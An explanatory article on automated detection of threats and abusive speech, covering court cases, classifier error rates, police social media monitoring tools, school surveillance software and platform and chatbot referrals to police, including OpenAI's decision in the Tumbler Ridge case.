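# Automated detection of threats and abusive speech by police and public-safety services

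## What counts as a threat, and how automated detection works in outline

Automated threat detection uses software to find threatening or abusive messages in collections too large for staff to read. Police forces and federal agencies run this software on public social media posts, and schools run it on pupils' accounts. Social media platforms and chatbot companies run it on what their users write and report some of the results to the police. A smaller group of products analyses sound from microphones and recorded calls.

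The main component of each system is a classifier, a program that assigns a message to a category or gives it a score. Simple classifiers look for listed words, while more complex ones learn statistical patterns from examples that people have labelled. The newest use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can follow instructions in words, such as to judge whether a message is a threat. In *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), the US Department of Justice said that AI in American criminal justice was still mostly conventional statistical analysis, with language processing spreading and generative systems beginning to appear.

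### One message, from posting to arrest

On 6 January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, learned that bad weather had closed Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster. He was due to fly from there nine days later to meet a woman in Northern Ireland. He told his roughly 600 Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" The High Court judgment in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012) describes how the post passed from person to person, each carrying out by hand a step that software now performs.

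The first step was collection. Five days after the post, the airport's duty security manager, who was off duty, searched Twitter for any mention of the airport and found the post. Monitoring software runs the same kind of search continuously. Later steps can't recover messages that the search terms miss. Two hours before the post, Chambers had joked to the woman that the pilots would expect him to demand "a more exotic location than NI". That message makes his tone much easier to read, but it doesn't name the airport, so a search on the name would have missed it. The court never saw her side of the conversation.

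A second manager, whose job was to grade every perceived threat to the airport as "credible" or "non-credible", graded the post "non-credible", partly because Chambers had used his own name and was about to fly from the airport. A classifier instead produces a score, such as 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, often from the words alone. A classifier given only the post would not have had access to the flight booking.

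The software's operator also sets a threshold, the score above which the software flags a message for attention. The airport's procedure had no such threshold. Staff passed on every threat, sending those they graded credible to the Ministry of Defence and the rest to the airport police.

After a message is flagged, a person reviews it. An alert is a flagged message that reaches an employee of a school, company or police force, who can close it or take it further. The airport police took no action themselves and referred the post to South Yorkshire Police.

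Police arrested Chambers at work on 13 January on suspicion of a bomb hoax and seized his phone and computer. On 10 February an investigating officer recorded that there was no evidence of anything beyond "a foolish comment posted on 'Twitter' as a joke". Prosecutors still charged him with sending a menacing message. Magistrates convicted him, the Crown Court upheld the conviction, and the High Court quashed it in July 2012, two and a half years after the post. Nobody who handled the message before the arrest had treated it as urgent, but each person passed it on out of procedure or caution.

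The sequence is almost the same when software replaces the off-duty manager. *A case on security professionals using AI tools to detect hate speech*, a short teaching case from the Embassy of Good Science, describes systems that scan public posts on X, Instagram and TikTok and flag possible hate speech. In this case, officers then check each flagged post against legal criteria such as incitement to violence.

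### Threats, abuse, hate speech and signs of self-harm

Many products flag several kinds of message together, but the differences between these kinds matter when a person has to respond. A threat is a statement that the speaker or someone else will harm a person or group. Abusive speech is insulting, harassing or hateful language, and much of it is lawful.

Abuse can be a crime in England without containing any threat, if it is "grossly offensive". *Communications Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites the case of a man who filmed the burning of a cardboard model of Grenfell Tower, where 72 people had died in a fire, and sent the video to two WhatsApp groups. The judges held that even shockingly bad taste was not enough, and that the sender must have intended the message to be grossly offensive or known that it was. Prosecutors need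 a senior colleague's approval to bring a charge over a grossly offensive message, but usually not over a menacing one.

Hate speech is harder to categorise because the law treats hatred in more than one way. Hatred can be a motive that makes another offence more serious. Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, told New Law Journal that threatening or abusive behaviour is an offence where the person intends to cause distress or is likely to, and that racial or religious hatred brings additional penalties. Stirring up racial or religious hatred is also an offence in its own right. According to Police Professional's *CPS signals tougher stance on protest hate speech* (2026), new guidance directs prosecutors to weigh a protest slogan's meaning and intent together with the wider national and international context. Prosecutors may therefore treat the same chant differently from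 one year to the next, but a text classifier has only the wording, which stays the same.

A pupil who writes about wanting to die is also writing about harm, but the pupil is the one in danger, and a police officer may not be the right person to send. Encouraging someone else to seriously harm themselves has been a crime under English law since January 2024. A cry for help and a message urging another person towards suicide can use mostly the same words.

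### What the courts look for beyond the words

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, and its exception for threats covers only serious ones, known as "true threats". In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old had told a discussion group at a Washington rally that he would refuse the draft and that, if the army ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights is ...", meaning President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the President, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole. It relied on the setting, the conditional form of the sentence and the reaction of the listeners, who according to his lawyer had laughed. Only the condition appears in the sentence itself, and a reader needs the previous sentence ("I am not going") to see that the speaker had ruled it out.

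In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court added a requirement about the speaker's state of mind. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some were plainly hostile ("Die."). Others, such as "Good morning sweetheart", were frightening only because they came from a stranger who would not stop. The singer stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury found him guilty.

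In Counterman v. Colorado, the Supreme Court said that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, whatever the author had in mind. To punish the author, though, the state must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence. The majority accepted that this makes some dangerous messages harder to prosecute but considered it justified, since people who are unsure where the line falls, or who fear that a court will misjudge them, tend to keep quiet about things they have a right to say. The justices set aside the judgment against Counterman because Colorado had not had to show that he had any awareness of how threatening his messages could seem, and they did not find the messages harmless.

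English law has several overlapping offences rather than one doctrine, and the judges in Chambers's case quoted a textbook's complaint of "disappointingly little coherence". Prosecutors had charged him under section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, which covers messages of a "menacing character" on a public network and carries up to six months in prison. Since 31 January 2024 they have also been able to use section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which carries up to five years. It covers messages that threaten death or serious harm, if the sender intended someone who saw the message to fear that the threat was real, or was reckless about causing that fear. Serious harm means grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration or serious financial loss. "I'll slap you" is a threat in ordinary English, but section 181 doesn't cover it, though section 127 might.

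An empty threat can be a crime under section 127. The High Court gave the example of a 1930s telephone operator who did not believe that an abusive caller would carry out his threat; the call was still menacing. The message must create fear or apprehension in the people who receive it or who might reasonably be expected to see it. The judges gave several reasons why Chambers's post did not do so. He had sent it to his followers, not to the airport. He had put his name to it, used language and punctuation that did not suit a serious warning, and allowed the authorities ample time to stop him. None of his followers seems to have thought anything of it, and there was no evidence that the airport took even minimal precautions. The judges added that someone who may have meant a message as a joke, even a poor one, is unlikely to have the state of mind the offence requires.

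A program could in principle have detected the exclamation marks, the named account and the week's notice in the post. It could not have determined the sender's intention, and the evidence about how people reacted did not exist when he posted it.

Before they charge, prosecutors in England and Wales weigh similar facts. The Crown Prosecution Service's list includes who the intended recipient was, whether a news event explains the message, and whether the sender knowingly joined a barrage of similar messages from other people. Software that scores one message at a time cannot detect a barrage. Developers also have no official definition to copy, because most of the key words, including "threatening" and "grossly offensive", have only their everyday meaning, according to a Crown Prosecution Service information pack. Police forces seem to apply these words unevenly. In *Campaigners urge Burnham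 to review UK's "anti free speech laws"* (2026), Big Brother Watch drew on freedom-of-information requests to describe a "postcode lottery" in the policing of speech. The group campaigns against these laws, so it is not a neutral source, but if neighbouring forces do draw the line in different places, no single threshold can suit them all.

### Wording, crime and the likelihood of violence

People discussing these systems often confuse three questions: whether a message's wording is threatening, whether the message is a crime, and whether the speaker will act. A text classifier can attempt to answer the first, while courts decide the second. The third is a prediction about a person, and neither the wording nor the law settles it.

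Chambers's post used threatening words, but it was not a crime, and he was never going to blow anything up. Counterman's good-morning messages contained no threatening words, yet Colorado prosecuted him partly for sending them. There was little evidence about whether he would ever have attacked the singer. He had hinted in his messages that he was watching her, and the state had no other evidence that he had followed her.

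Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a person is likely to commit violence, focus on the third question. The US Department of Justice's *School Threats Prevention Resource Guide* distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats have neither the intention nor the means to carry them out, and a person can be dangerous without threatening anyone. Assessors therefore look for what the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Threat Assessment Glossary* (2019) calls attack-related behaviours, the things a person must do before a physical assault, such as getting a weapon.

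The wording of a threat carries some information about risk. In the FBI's scale of threat levels, as reproduced by Texas State University Police, a low-level threat is vague, implausible or short of detail, while a medium-level threat is more concrete and suggests that the writer has given some thought to how to carry it out. Software can look for such detail. But the low level also includes threats from a young child with laughter in the background and from a known caller who has rung many times before, and a transcript of the words would show neither sign.

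The best argument for searching messages comes from research on school shootings. In a 2002 guide, the US Secret Service and US Department of Education reported that attackers rarely acted on impulse, that their planning was often observable, and that before most attacks other children knew what was coming. Some of that knowledge is presumably now in chats and posts. It may not take the form of a threat, however, and software has to look for different things to find a worried message between friends than to find a sentence beginning "I will kill". Once a message has come to light, FEMA's *The Threat Assessment Process* gives the assessment to a team drawn from police, social services and mental health providers, who consider everything that shapes the decisions of the person being assessed as well as the threat itself.

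### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless message that it flags, and a false negative is a real threat that it does not. Suppose that software screens 100 messages, of which 10 are real threats, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
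| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the software flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are threats, here 9 of 18, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the software flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The software sorted 90 of the 100 messages correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though half the messages flagged for a police officer to review were harmless.

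Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the operator raises it, the software might flag only 6 of the threats and 2 of the harmless messages. Precision rises to 75%, but recall drops to 60%, so the software misses four threats instead of one. Better software can improve both figures, but if the operator raises recall only by changing the threshold, the software will flag at least as many harmless messages as before. The example also assumes a high rate of threats, one message in ten, and precision is lower where threats are rarer.

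All of these figures depend on who decided that ten of the messages were "real threats", and on what that person counted as a threat. Chambers's post is a correct flag if the label means threatening wording, but a false positive if it means a crime or a danger to the airport. A developer who tests a product against labels for wording can report high precision even if hardly any of the flagged writers would ever have hurt anyone.

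## Police monitoring of public social media posts

The off-duty manager at Robin Hood Airport searched one website for a name. Commercial monitoring tools run similar searches across many sites at once, and police forces have bought them for more than a decade. Eledroos and Crockford (2018), writing for the civil liberties group ACLU of Massachusetts, cite a 2014 survey of 1,200 American law enforcement agencies in which 80% used some form of social media surveillance. That category is probably broad enough to include an officer looking up a suspect's page by hand. Much of the public information about these tools comes from the companies that sell them, and there is far less evidence of how police use them.

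### What an officer enters and what comes back

The maker of a monitoring tool can receive new posts directly from a platform through a data feed. Without a feed, the maker can scrape posts, using a program that opens public pages and copies them. Neither method normally reaches posts shared only with friends, so some police also use fake accounts. Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli surveillance company, developed Lynx, a product for running such accounts, according to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026).

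The officer then enters words, phrases or hashtags, and can usually combine them, for example to find posts that contain "school" and "gun" but not "water gun". A location search starts from a point on a map. Snaptrends' *Law Enforcement & Investigations Use Cases* (2015), a sales brochure, promised to identify posts within 5 to 15 feet of where they originated. Many posts carry no coordinates, and Liferaft, whose software police in Virginia use, advertises an "inferred location", presumably an estimate from other clues. The officer can save any search and receive an email or text message when a new post matches.

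Other searches start from a person. Cobwebs also developed Tangles, which the American company Penlink now sells. According to leaked training manuals that Citizen Lab examined, the user enters a name, email address, phone number or username and gets back the person's online accounts, posts, contacts, interests and event attendances. The sources include Facebook, TikTok, the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo. The user can save the results as a "target card", ask for alerts, and draw a network map that groups people by mutual friends or workplaces. A person can appear on the map because of a friend, even if they have never written anything hostile.

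Some companies also offer to score people. Voyager Labs told Los Angeles police that it could measure how strongly a person held ideological beliefs from their posts, their online friends, and even people with no direct connection to them. It also claimed that it could accurately assess an individual's risk to public safety. The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises* rejects the claim, because the posts of people who commit violence resemble those of countless users who never do. A list of online friends is also poor evidence of the preparations for violence that threat assessors look for.

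### Boston's keyword searches and the end of Geofeedia

Geofeedia sold access to social media posts sorted by location. Boston's police tried the service for two weeks in January 2014 and two more that November, then paid $26,698 to use it from January 2015 to May 2016. About 15 employees had access, mostly analysts at the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, a federally funded office that shares information between agencies. All three of the department's contracts were under $10,000, the threshold for inviting public bids. The centre's director had asked the company to keep one of them under that figure, warning that bidding would cause delay and "create additional risks".

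The ACLU of Massachusetts used a public records request to obtain about 1,900 of the email alerts that Geofeedia sent to the department. Eledroos and Crockford describe the search terms and some of the posts they brought in:

| Search term | What it brought in |
|---|---|
| "protest", "#blacklivesmatter", "Ferguson" | Posts about protests over a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri, and a city councillor's Facebook post on poverty and health care |
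| "ISIS" | Jokes and comments on the news |
| "ummah" (Arabic for "community") | An appeal to Muslims to join an annual charity walk against hunger |
| "#muslimlivesmatter" | Tweets about an attack at a synagogue in Copenhagen |

About 67% of the alerts came from a category the department named "Islamic Extremist Terminology". It contained the names of terrorist groups, but also ordinary religious words such as "jannah" (paradise). Analysts had chosen the terms and categories with the help of samples from Geofeedia.

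Eledroos and Crockford found no post that appeared to link its author to terrorism or other violence. If they are right, the searches had zero precision in finding violent people. Their organisation campaigns against this kind of monitoring, but the alerts came from the department itself. The records don't show what analysts did after reading the alerts, and nobody counted the threats that the searches missed, so recall is unknown. Eledroos and Crockford acknowledge one possible success. Analysts also tracked young dirt-bike riders in the city, which may have helped police make some of 14 arrests for reckless driving in 2016.

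The department replied that it chose keywords in response to events and did not target individuals, Daily Sabah (2018) reported. According to The Express Tribune, analysts vetted the alerts and discarded the data once they had ruled out a public safety issue. Responding to events explains the choice of "Ferguson" better than that of "jannah", a word that Muslims use regardless of the news. Vetting limits what happens to people after an alert, but analysts still read their posts.

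Geofeedia's police business collapsed because the company lost access to social media data. In September 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published records in which Geofeedia marketed itself to police as a way to track dissidents. The following month the ACLU obtained records showing that Twitter, Facebook and Instagram were giving Geofeedia user data, and all three ended its access. Geofeedia, which had received most of its content from Twitter, laid off half its staff. Boston had just invited bids for a $1.4 million replacement. Police commissioner William Evans defended the plan, saying, "We're not going after ordinary people," but withdrew it after a public backlash.

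Other companies continued to collect data from the same platforms. US procurement records list Facebook, Instagram and Twitter among the sources for Tangles, a Cobwebs product. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned Cobwebs after observing its customers use accounts to trick people into revealing information and often to target activists and opposition politicians. Cobwebs said Meta's report was false.

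### Social Sentinel in colleges and schools

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in 2015 to find threats of suicides and shootings. They told colleges and schools that it compared more than a billion posts a day with its "language of harm" and warned officials almost immediately. The company said the software could distinguish different meanings of the same word, but gave few details of how. At least 38 colleges and at least 52 Texas school districts used it. One of those districts was Uvalde, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in May 2022.

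The Dallas Morning News' *The Black Box* (2022) analysed more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between 2015 and 2019. None seemed to contain an imminent, serious threat of violence or self-harm. The service alerted Gulf Coast State College in Florida to a tweet about a fishing tournament with a spear gun among the prizes, and to a pop lyric about shooting stars. Another alert was for a joke that Hamburger Helper, a boxed dinner mix, can't help a hamburger that won't admit it has a problem. Only these four colleges released the text of their alerts, so they may not be typical. However, officials at 13 colleges had raised concerns about the service, and 11 of those colleges had stopped using it.

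The company told Gulf Coast that it had cut irrelevant alerts by more than half, and later by 80%. By January 2019 it was telling schools that the cut had reached 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of alerts was irrelevant before the cuts. Ed Reynolds, police chief at the University of North Texas, defended the system but estimated that 99.9% of its alerts needed no action, or 999 for every one that did. Cutting those 999 by 90% would leave about 100 useless alerts for each useful one, a precision of roughly 1%.

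Busy staff often leave alerts like these unread. Kennesaw State University in Georgia viewed only 34% of the alerts it received between April and September 2020, so it could have missed a real threat among the rest. An administrator at North Carolina A&T estimated that 90% of alerts were false positives and could name only a couple of situations in a year that the university hadn't already known about.

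None of the colleges could point to a student whose life the service had saved. David Perry, a former police chief at Florida State University, said publicly that it had saved one who posted a cry for help. The university confirmed that it had used the service but would not answer questions about the incident, and Perry had produced marketing material for the company while he was chief. In two other cases, alerts may have helped people who weren't students, though nobody could say how either case ended. J.P. Guilbault, chief executive of Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, said that staff and police had stopped children from killing themselves, but he gave no specific case on a college campus when asked. His company called the newspaper's findings inaccurate and "significantly outdated". A prevented suicide is hard to prove, and colleges have reasons to protect a student's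 privacy, but after seven years on the market the service had no success that an outsider could verify.

One alert did lead to an arrest. In early 2018 an athletics employee at Arizona State University noticed angry tweets by Robbie Robinson, who had quit the football team while depressed, and sent them to the campus police. Social Sentinel flagged a tweet of his about trying to buy a gun and wanting to "Spray the stadium up", but only after the police had entered his details in the software. More than 60 officers converged on the apartment where he was staying, and he surrendered after two hours. Nobody found a gun. Robinson said that he had been describing past suicidal thoughts and that police had misunderstood him. He spent nearly seven months in jail and pleaded guilty to a lesser felony, disruption of an educational institution.

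### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Boston's police still monitor social media. In May 2026 the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, published more than 1,000 pages of internal documents that it had first requested in 2020. The intelligence centre now uses fake accounts and software from several vendors, including Chorus Intelligence Suite. Analysts use the fake accounts mainly to watch people, but may also befriend or message them. They don't have to record their continuing use of an account. In reports it circulated before the November 2024 election, the centre began by saying that it knew of no specific, credible threat. One item was about an attempt in Tennessee to fly an armed drone into an energy facility.

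A separate Boston unit, the Youth Violence Strike Force, watches minors' accounts for signs of gang activity and gun violence. Its officers also have instructions to monitor gang members' relatives and associates, including those under no suspicion. The department began drafting a social media policy in February 2022 and had not finished it by May 2026.

Police in Henrico County, Virginia, have more recently adopted Liferaft, a social media monitoring tool (Henrico Citizen, *An inside look at Henrico Police’s new social media monitoring technology*). Carahsoft, a reseller, says it helps analysts quickly assess whether a potential threat is credible (*A Decision Platform for Threat and Protective Intelligence*). In April 2026 Misty Rountree, vice chair of the county board, told colleagues that Liferaft assigns threat scores and uses AI to link accounts to people, but she gave no example of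 an officer relying on a score. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Vice chair raises concerns over Flock cameras and social-media monitoring* (2026), an AI-written summary that warns it may contain mistakes. In October the county cancelled a separate contract, for licence-plate cameras, over privacy concerns (WTVR, *Henrico cancels Flock camera contract, citing privacy concerns*, 2026).

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, has bought several of these tools. In September 2025 it disclosed a five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs, a platform that began by tracking news and opinion for public relations firms and political campaigns. The contract's stated purpose is "real-time data analysis for criminal investigations", according to Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*.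 Zignal claims in its pamphlet that it analyzes more than 8 billion posts a day, and the real-time speed is also the vendor's claim.

That same month ICE paid $2 million for Tangles and its add-on Webloc, which tracks phones through location data from apps and advertising. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026), Tangles lets the agency look for faces in an image and try to identify them, rate the sentiment of a target's posts, and put accounts on a watch list. ICE needs no warrant for any of this. An internal report by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, describes staff using Tangles to compile dossiers on protesters, according to Citizen Lab.

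ICE has also planned to have contractors monitor social media posts. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* describes federal records that proposed 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California, working around the clock to find leads for deportation raids. The work could have started in May 2026, though the agency was still gauging interest when the records became public. These analysts would be looking for people to arrest, so a post could be useful to them without being threatening or abusive.

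Outside the United States, secrecy makes it harder to establish which agencies use these tools. El Salvador's national police bought Webloc in 2021, and a leaked technical proposal for a contract there describes Tangles' face recognition. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022 and was still using it in 2026. Because Cobwebs sold Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, its social media tool, both agencies probably have Tangles too, but the evidence for phone tracking is stronger. When Citizen Lab asked British police forces about Webloc, five said they held no information on it and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. ShadowDragon (2026), an American company, has offered its social media investigation tools to British public bodies through a government marketplace, but the offer doesn't identify any police customers.

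### The case for monitoring and the objections

Police argue that people announce crimes online and that ignoring public posts means neglecting evidence. In 2016 Boston's police department called monitoring software an essential modern policing tool (WBUR, 2016). The argument gains some weight from the finding that other children often knew of a school attack beforehand, since a friend's worried post may be the only warning.

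New York State pays for more limited searches at a crime analysis centre in Monroe County, where analysts search social media seconds after an incident such as a shooting and pass what they find to the officers on their way. The state hopes to trace illegal guns, arrest suspects and sometimes stop a conflict, according to WHEC's *Internet Police*. Unlike Boston's searches for "ummah", these searches start from a known crime, time and place, so a relevant post should be much easier to find than one threat among a billion unrelated messages.

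The civil liberties objection is partly about effectiveness. In 2008 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded in a study for the Department of Homeland Security that automatically identifying terrorists through data mining was not feasible. Large language models have been developed since then, and today's software may sort messages better, but it would still have to predict conduct from posts that mostly look like everyone else's.

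Other criticisms would apply even if the software worked well. People who know that police are reading their posts may stop writing about politics or religion. Labour unions made this argument in October 2025 when they sued the US government over what they called a "mass, viewpoint-driven surveillance program" aimed at immigrants' political speech. Monitoring also affects some groups more than others when the search terms come from one faith or one protest movement. In MPR News' *As police monitor social media, legal lines become blurred* (2014), law professor Ryan Calo warned police that a search using the word "Muslim" would almost certainly bring constitutional scrutiny. Boston's analysts began tracking "#muslimlivesmatter" in 2015.

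The two sides disagree most sharply over whether police may search the posts of people not suspected of a crime. Eledroos and Crockford want Boston to ban the collection of information about anyone not suspected of a specific crime, with exceptions for cases such as missing persons. The ban would rule out searching strangers' posts for unreported threats, which is the service Social Sentinel's customers paid for. It might allow the searches in Monroe County, although a search around the scene of a shooting also collects bystanders' posts.

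## Referrals to police from schools, platforms and chatbot companies

Police monitoring tools mostly cover public posts. Schools and technology companies can also read private messages on accounts they run, and many now screen those messages for signs of violence. A report from one of them to the police is called a referral. The school or company chooses which cases to refer, often under rules it wrote itself.

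### Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert in schools

Thousands of American school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to check what pupils write, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle scans activity on school laptops and tablets around the clock. It also scans a school account when the pupil opens it on a personal device, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a news investigation. Lawrence Public Schools, a Kansas district, assures parents that Gaggle can't monitor a pupil's own phone or social media accounts, but Gaggle can still scan a poem that a pupil writes at home in a school account.

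When the software flags something, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at Gaggle. Reviewers sort flagged material into "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations", according to *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal commentary on the product. The last category covers imminent dangers such as suicide or violence. In these cases, Gaggle phones the district's emergency contacts, who might include a principal or a counsellor. Under the policy in Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, staff call the local authorities only if three attempts to reach those contacts fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger. They then ask for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the child is safe.

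That policy applies only to Gaggle's staff, and schools can call the police about any alert they receive. Police also become involved when nobody suspects a crime. In Polk County, Florida, officers said at public meetings that the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that these led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law that lets the authorities order a mental health evaluation.

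In *Lightspeed's response to AP's coverage of school safety tech*, Lightspeed Systems describes Lightspeed Alert as a tool only for school-managed devices and accounts. Bethel Public Schools tells parents in *Lightspeed Alert* that the software also scans internet searches on personal devices logged into the school network or a school Google account. Bethel's description is more specific, and probably the better guide for pupils who use their own phones on school wifi.

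The software can detect text that a pupil types but never sends. A student journalist at a Florida arts school that was testing Lightspeed Alert told Lurye that two pupils had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Staff took them away about five minutes later, she said.

Lightspeed Alert rates each item as a low, medium, high or imminent risk, and the district decides who reviews it. Some districts use their own counsellors or safety officers, while others pay for Lightspeed's reviewers. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Will human review monitor alerts outside of school hours?*, the company also offers a version in which its staff do not review alerts. In *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, its competitor Gaggle advertises that a person reviews every alert.

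BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure* sets out what staff in the Illinois district should do at each alert level. Low and medium alerts appear on a dashboard and require no action. Principals or other building administrators are the first in the district to review high alerts, and they close the harmless ones. For imminent alerts, which require verified signs of immediate danger, Lightspeed's staff may telephone the school. In *School Violence Prevention*, Lightspeed Systems says its specialists escalate imminent threats to "district safety personnel and/or law enforcement". That wording does not rule out the police hearing about a pupil before the school does.

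Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, says schools should use the product to intervene before a problem reaches the police. After a 13-year-old in Tennessee spent a night in jail over a joke in a monitored school chat, Patterson said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment". Tennessee law, however, gave the school little discretion to do that.

### Tennessee's duty to report

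Since July 2021, Tennessee has required anyone who knows of a threat of mass violence at a school to report it immediately to the police and the school. Knowingly failing to report is a misdemeanour. The statute, as reproduced in WomensLaw's *Threats of school-related mass violence; offenses and penalties*, defines mass violence as an act that a reasonable person would think could kill or seriously injure two or more people. The duty applies to "any person", which on its face includes a monitoring company's reviewer as well as a teacher.

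Lurye attributes this duty to a 2023 law, but BillTrack50 (2021) lists failure to report as an offence in a 2021 bill. The 2023 law, Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 299* (2023), added a school punishment by making a threat of mass violence a "zero tolerance" offence. Ballard's *Reminder of New Zero Tolerance Offense* (2023) told the state's school directors that this means expulsion for a calendar year unless the director modifies the punishment in an individual case. A principal who received an alert about an obvious joke therefore risked prosecution by keeping it from the police, while the statute set no penalty for reporting it. Staff at Robin Hood Airport followed a similar rule when they passed on Paul Chambers's tweet after grading it "non-credible", but they didn't face a criminal charge for using their judgment.

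In 2024, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 882* required schools to assess each pupil's threat and their directors to report the "valid" ones to the police. The older duty to report any threat remained in force, so a director who reported only "valid" threats could apparently comply with the new rule and still break the old one.

A further amendment, in force since 1 July 2026, limits the duty to credible threats. According to the official summary on FastDemocracy (2026), a threat is credible if it causes another person to reasonably expect an act of mass violence. School staff may now close an alert about a joke without breaking the law, so it is more important that the alert shows them the rest of the conversation. ProPublica notes that Tennessee law still doesn't require police to consider whether a reported threat is credible before they arrest or charge a child.

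### Voluntary reports and Europe's Article 18

Social media companies also screen private messages. In one case Lurye describes, Snapchat's software detected a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story, a post that only selected friends can see. The company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

Reports like this are generally voluntary in the United States. The federal Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency can't wait. The company can act on its own initiative, as Snapchat did, or answer an emergency request from the police. In *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026. That figure doesn't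 include cases the company chose to refer itself.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes reporting compulsory for hosting services, which store content that their users provide. Under Article 18, a service that becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person" must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. This applies whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. If the service can't identify the state, it must inform the authorities where it is based, the EU police agency Europol, or both. The largest platforms have had this duty since August 2023 and hosting services of every size since February 2024, according to the *FAQs* of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police.

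The BKA wants each report to contain the suspicious content, the time of publication, the account details and, if available, the IP address, which can help officers trace the user. The categories on its form are terrorism, hate crime, child sexual offences, human trafficking, violence and "other". Suicide is not an offence in Germany, so companies don't have to report messages about it, but they may.

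Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains no list of crimes, and each company has to judge its own cases. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* that the article "remains open for interpretation" on which offences it covers and what information companies must provide. It collected views on these points between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions*.

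The duty begins only when a company becomes aware of something, so a company that screens heavily could acquire a duty whenever a reviewer reads something alarming. A company that screens nothing may have little to report. A chatbot's stored conversations less obviously count as hosting than a social network's posts do. Article 18 also requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, even if the danger is not imminent. OpenAI was using a stricter test in June 2025, when its staff considered whether to refer a Canadian user to police.

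### The Tumbler Ridge case

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Christian (2026), drawing on the same reporting, writes that employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

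On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Staff had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account, but they had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police. By O'Leary's account, the software worked, picking out one dangerous user among hundreds of millions, and the case stopped when staff applied that threshold.

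Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that would have depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do over the next eight months. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

Staff concern went beyond this one account. In *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, Wells reported for The Wall Street Journal that employees had objected to the company's failures to alert police when users described plans for real violence.

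### A looser test and the promises to Canada

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. OpenAI's public wording also changed between *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Where the wording appears | When OpenAI refers a user to the police |
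|---|---|
| O'Leary, on the decision of June 2025 | "credible and imminent planning" |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | It "may" refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| O'Leary, on the criteria in February 2026 | The risk may be imminent even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing |
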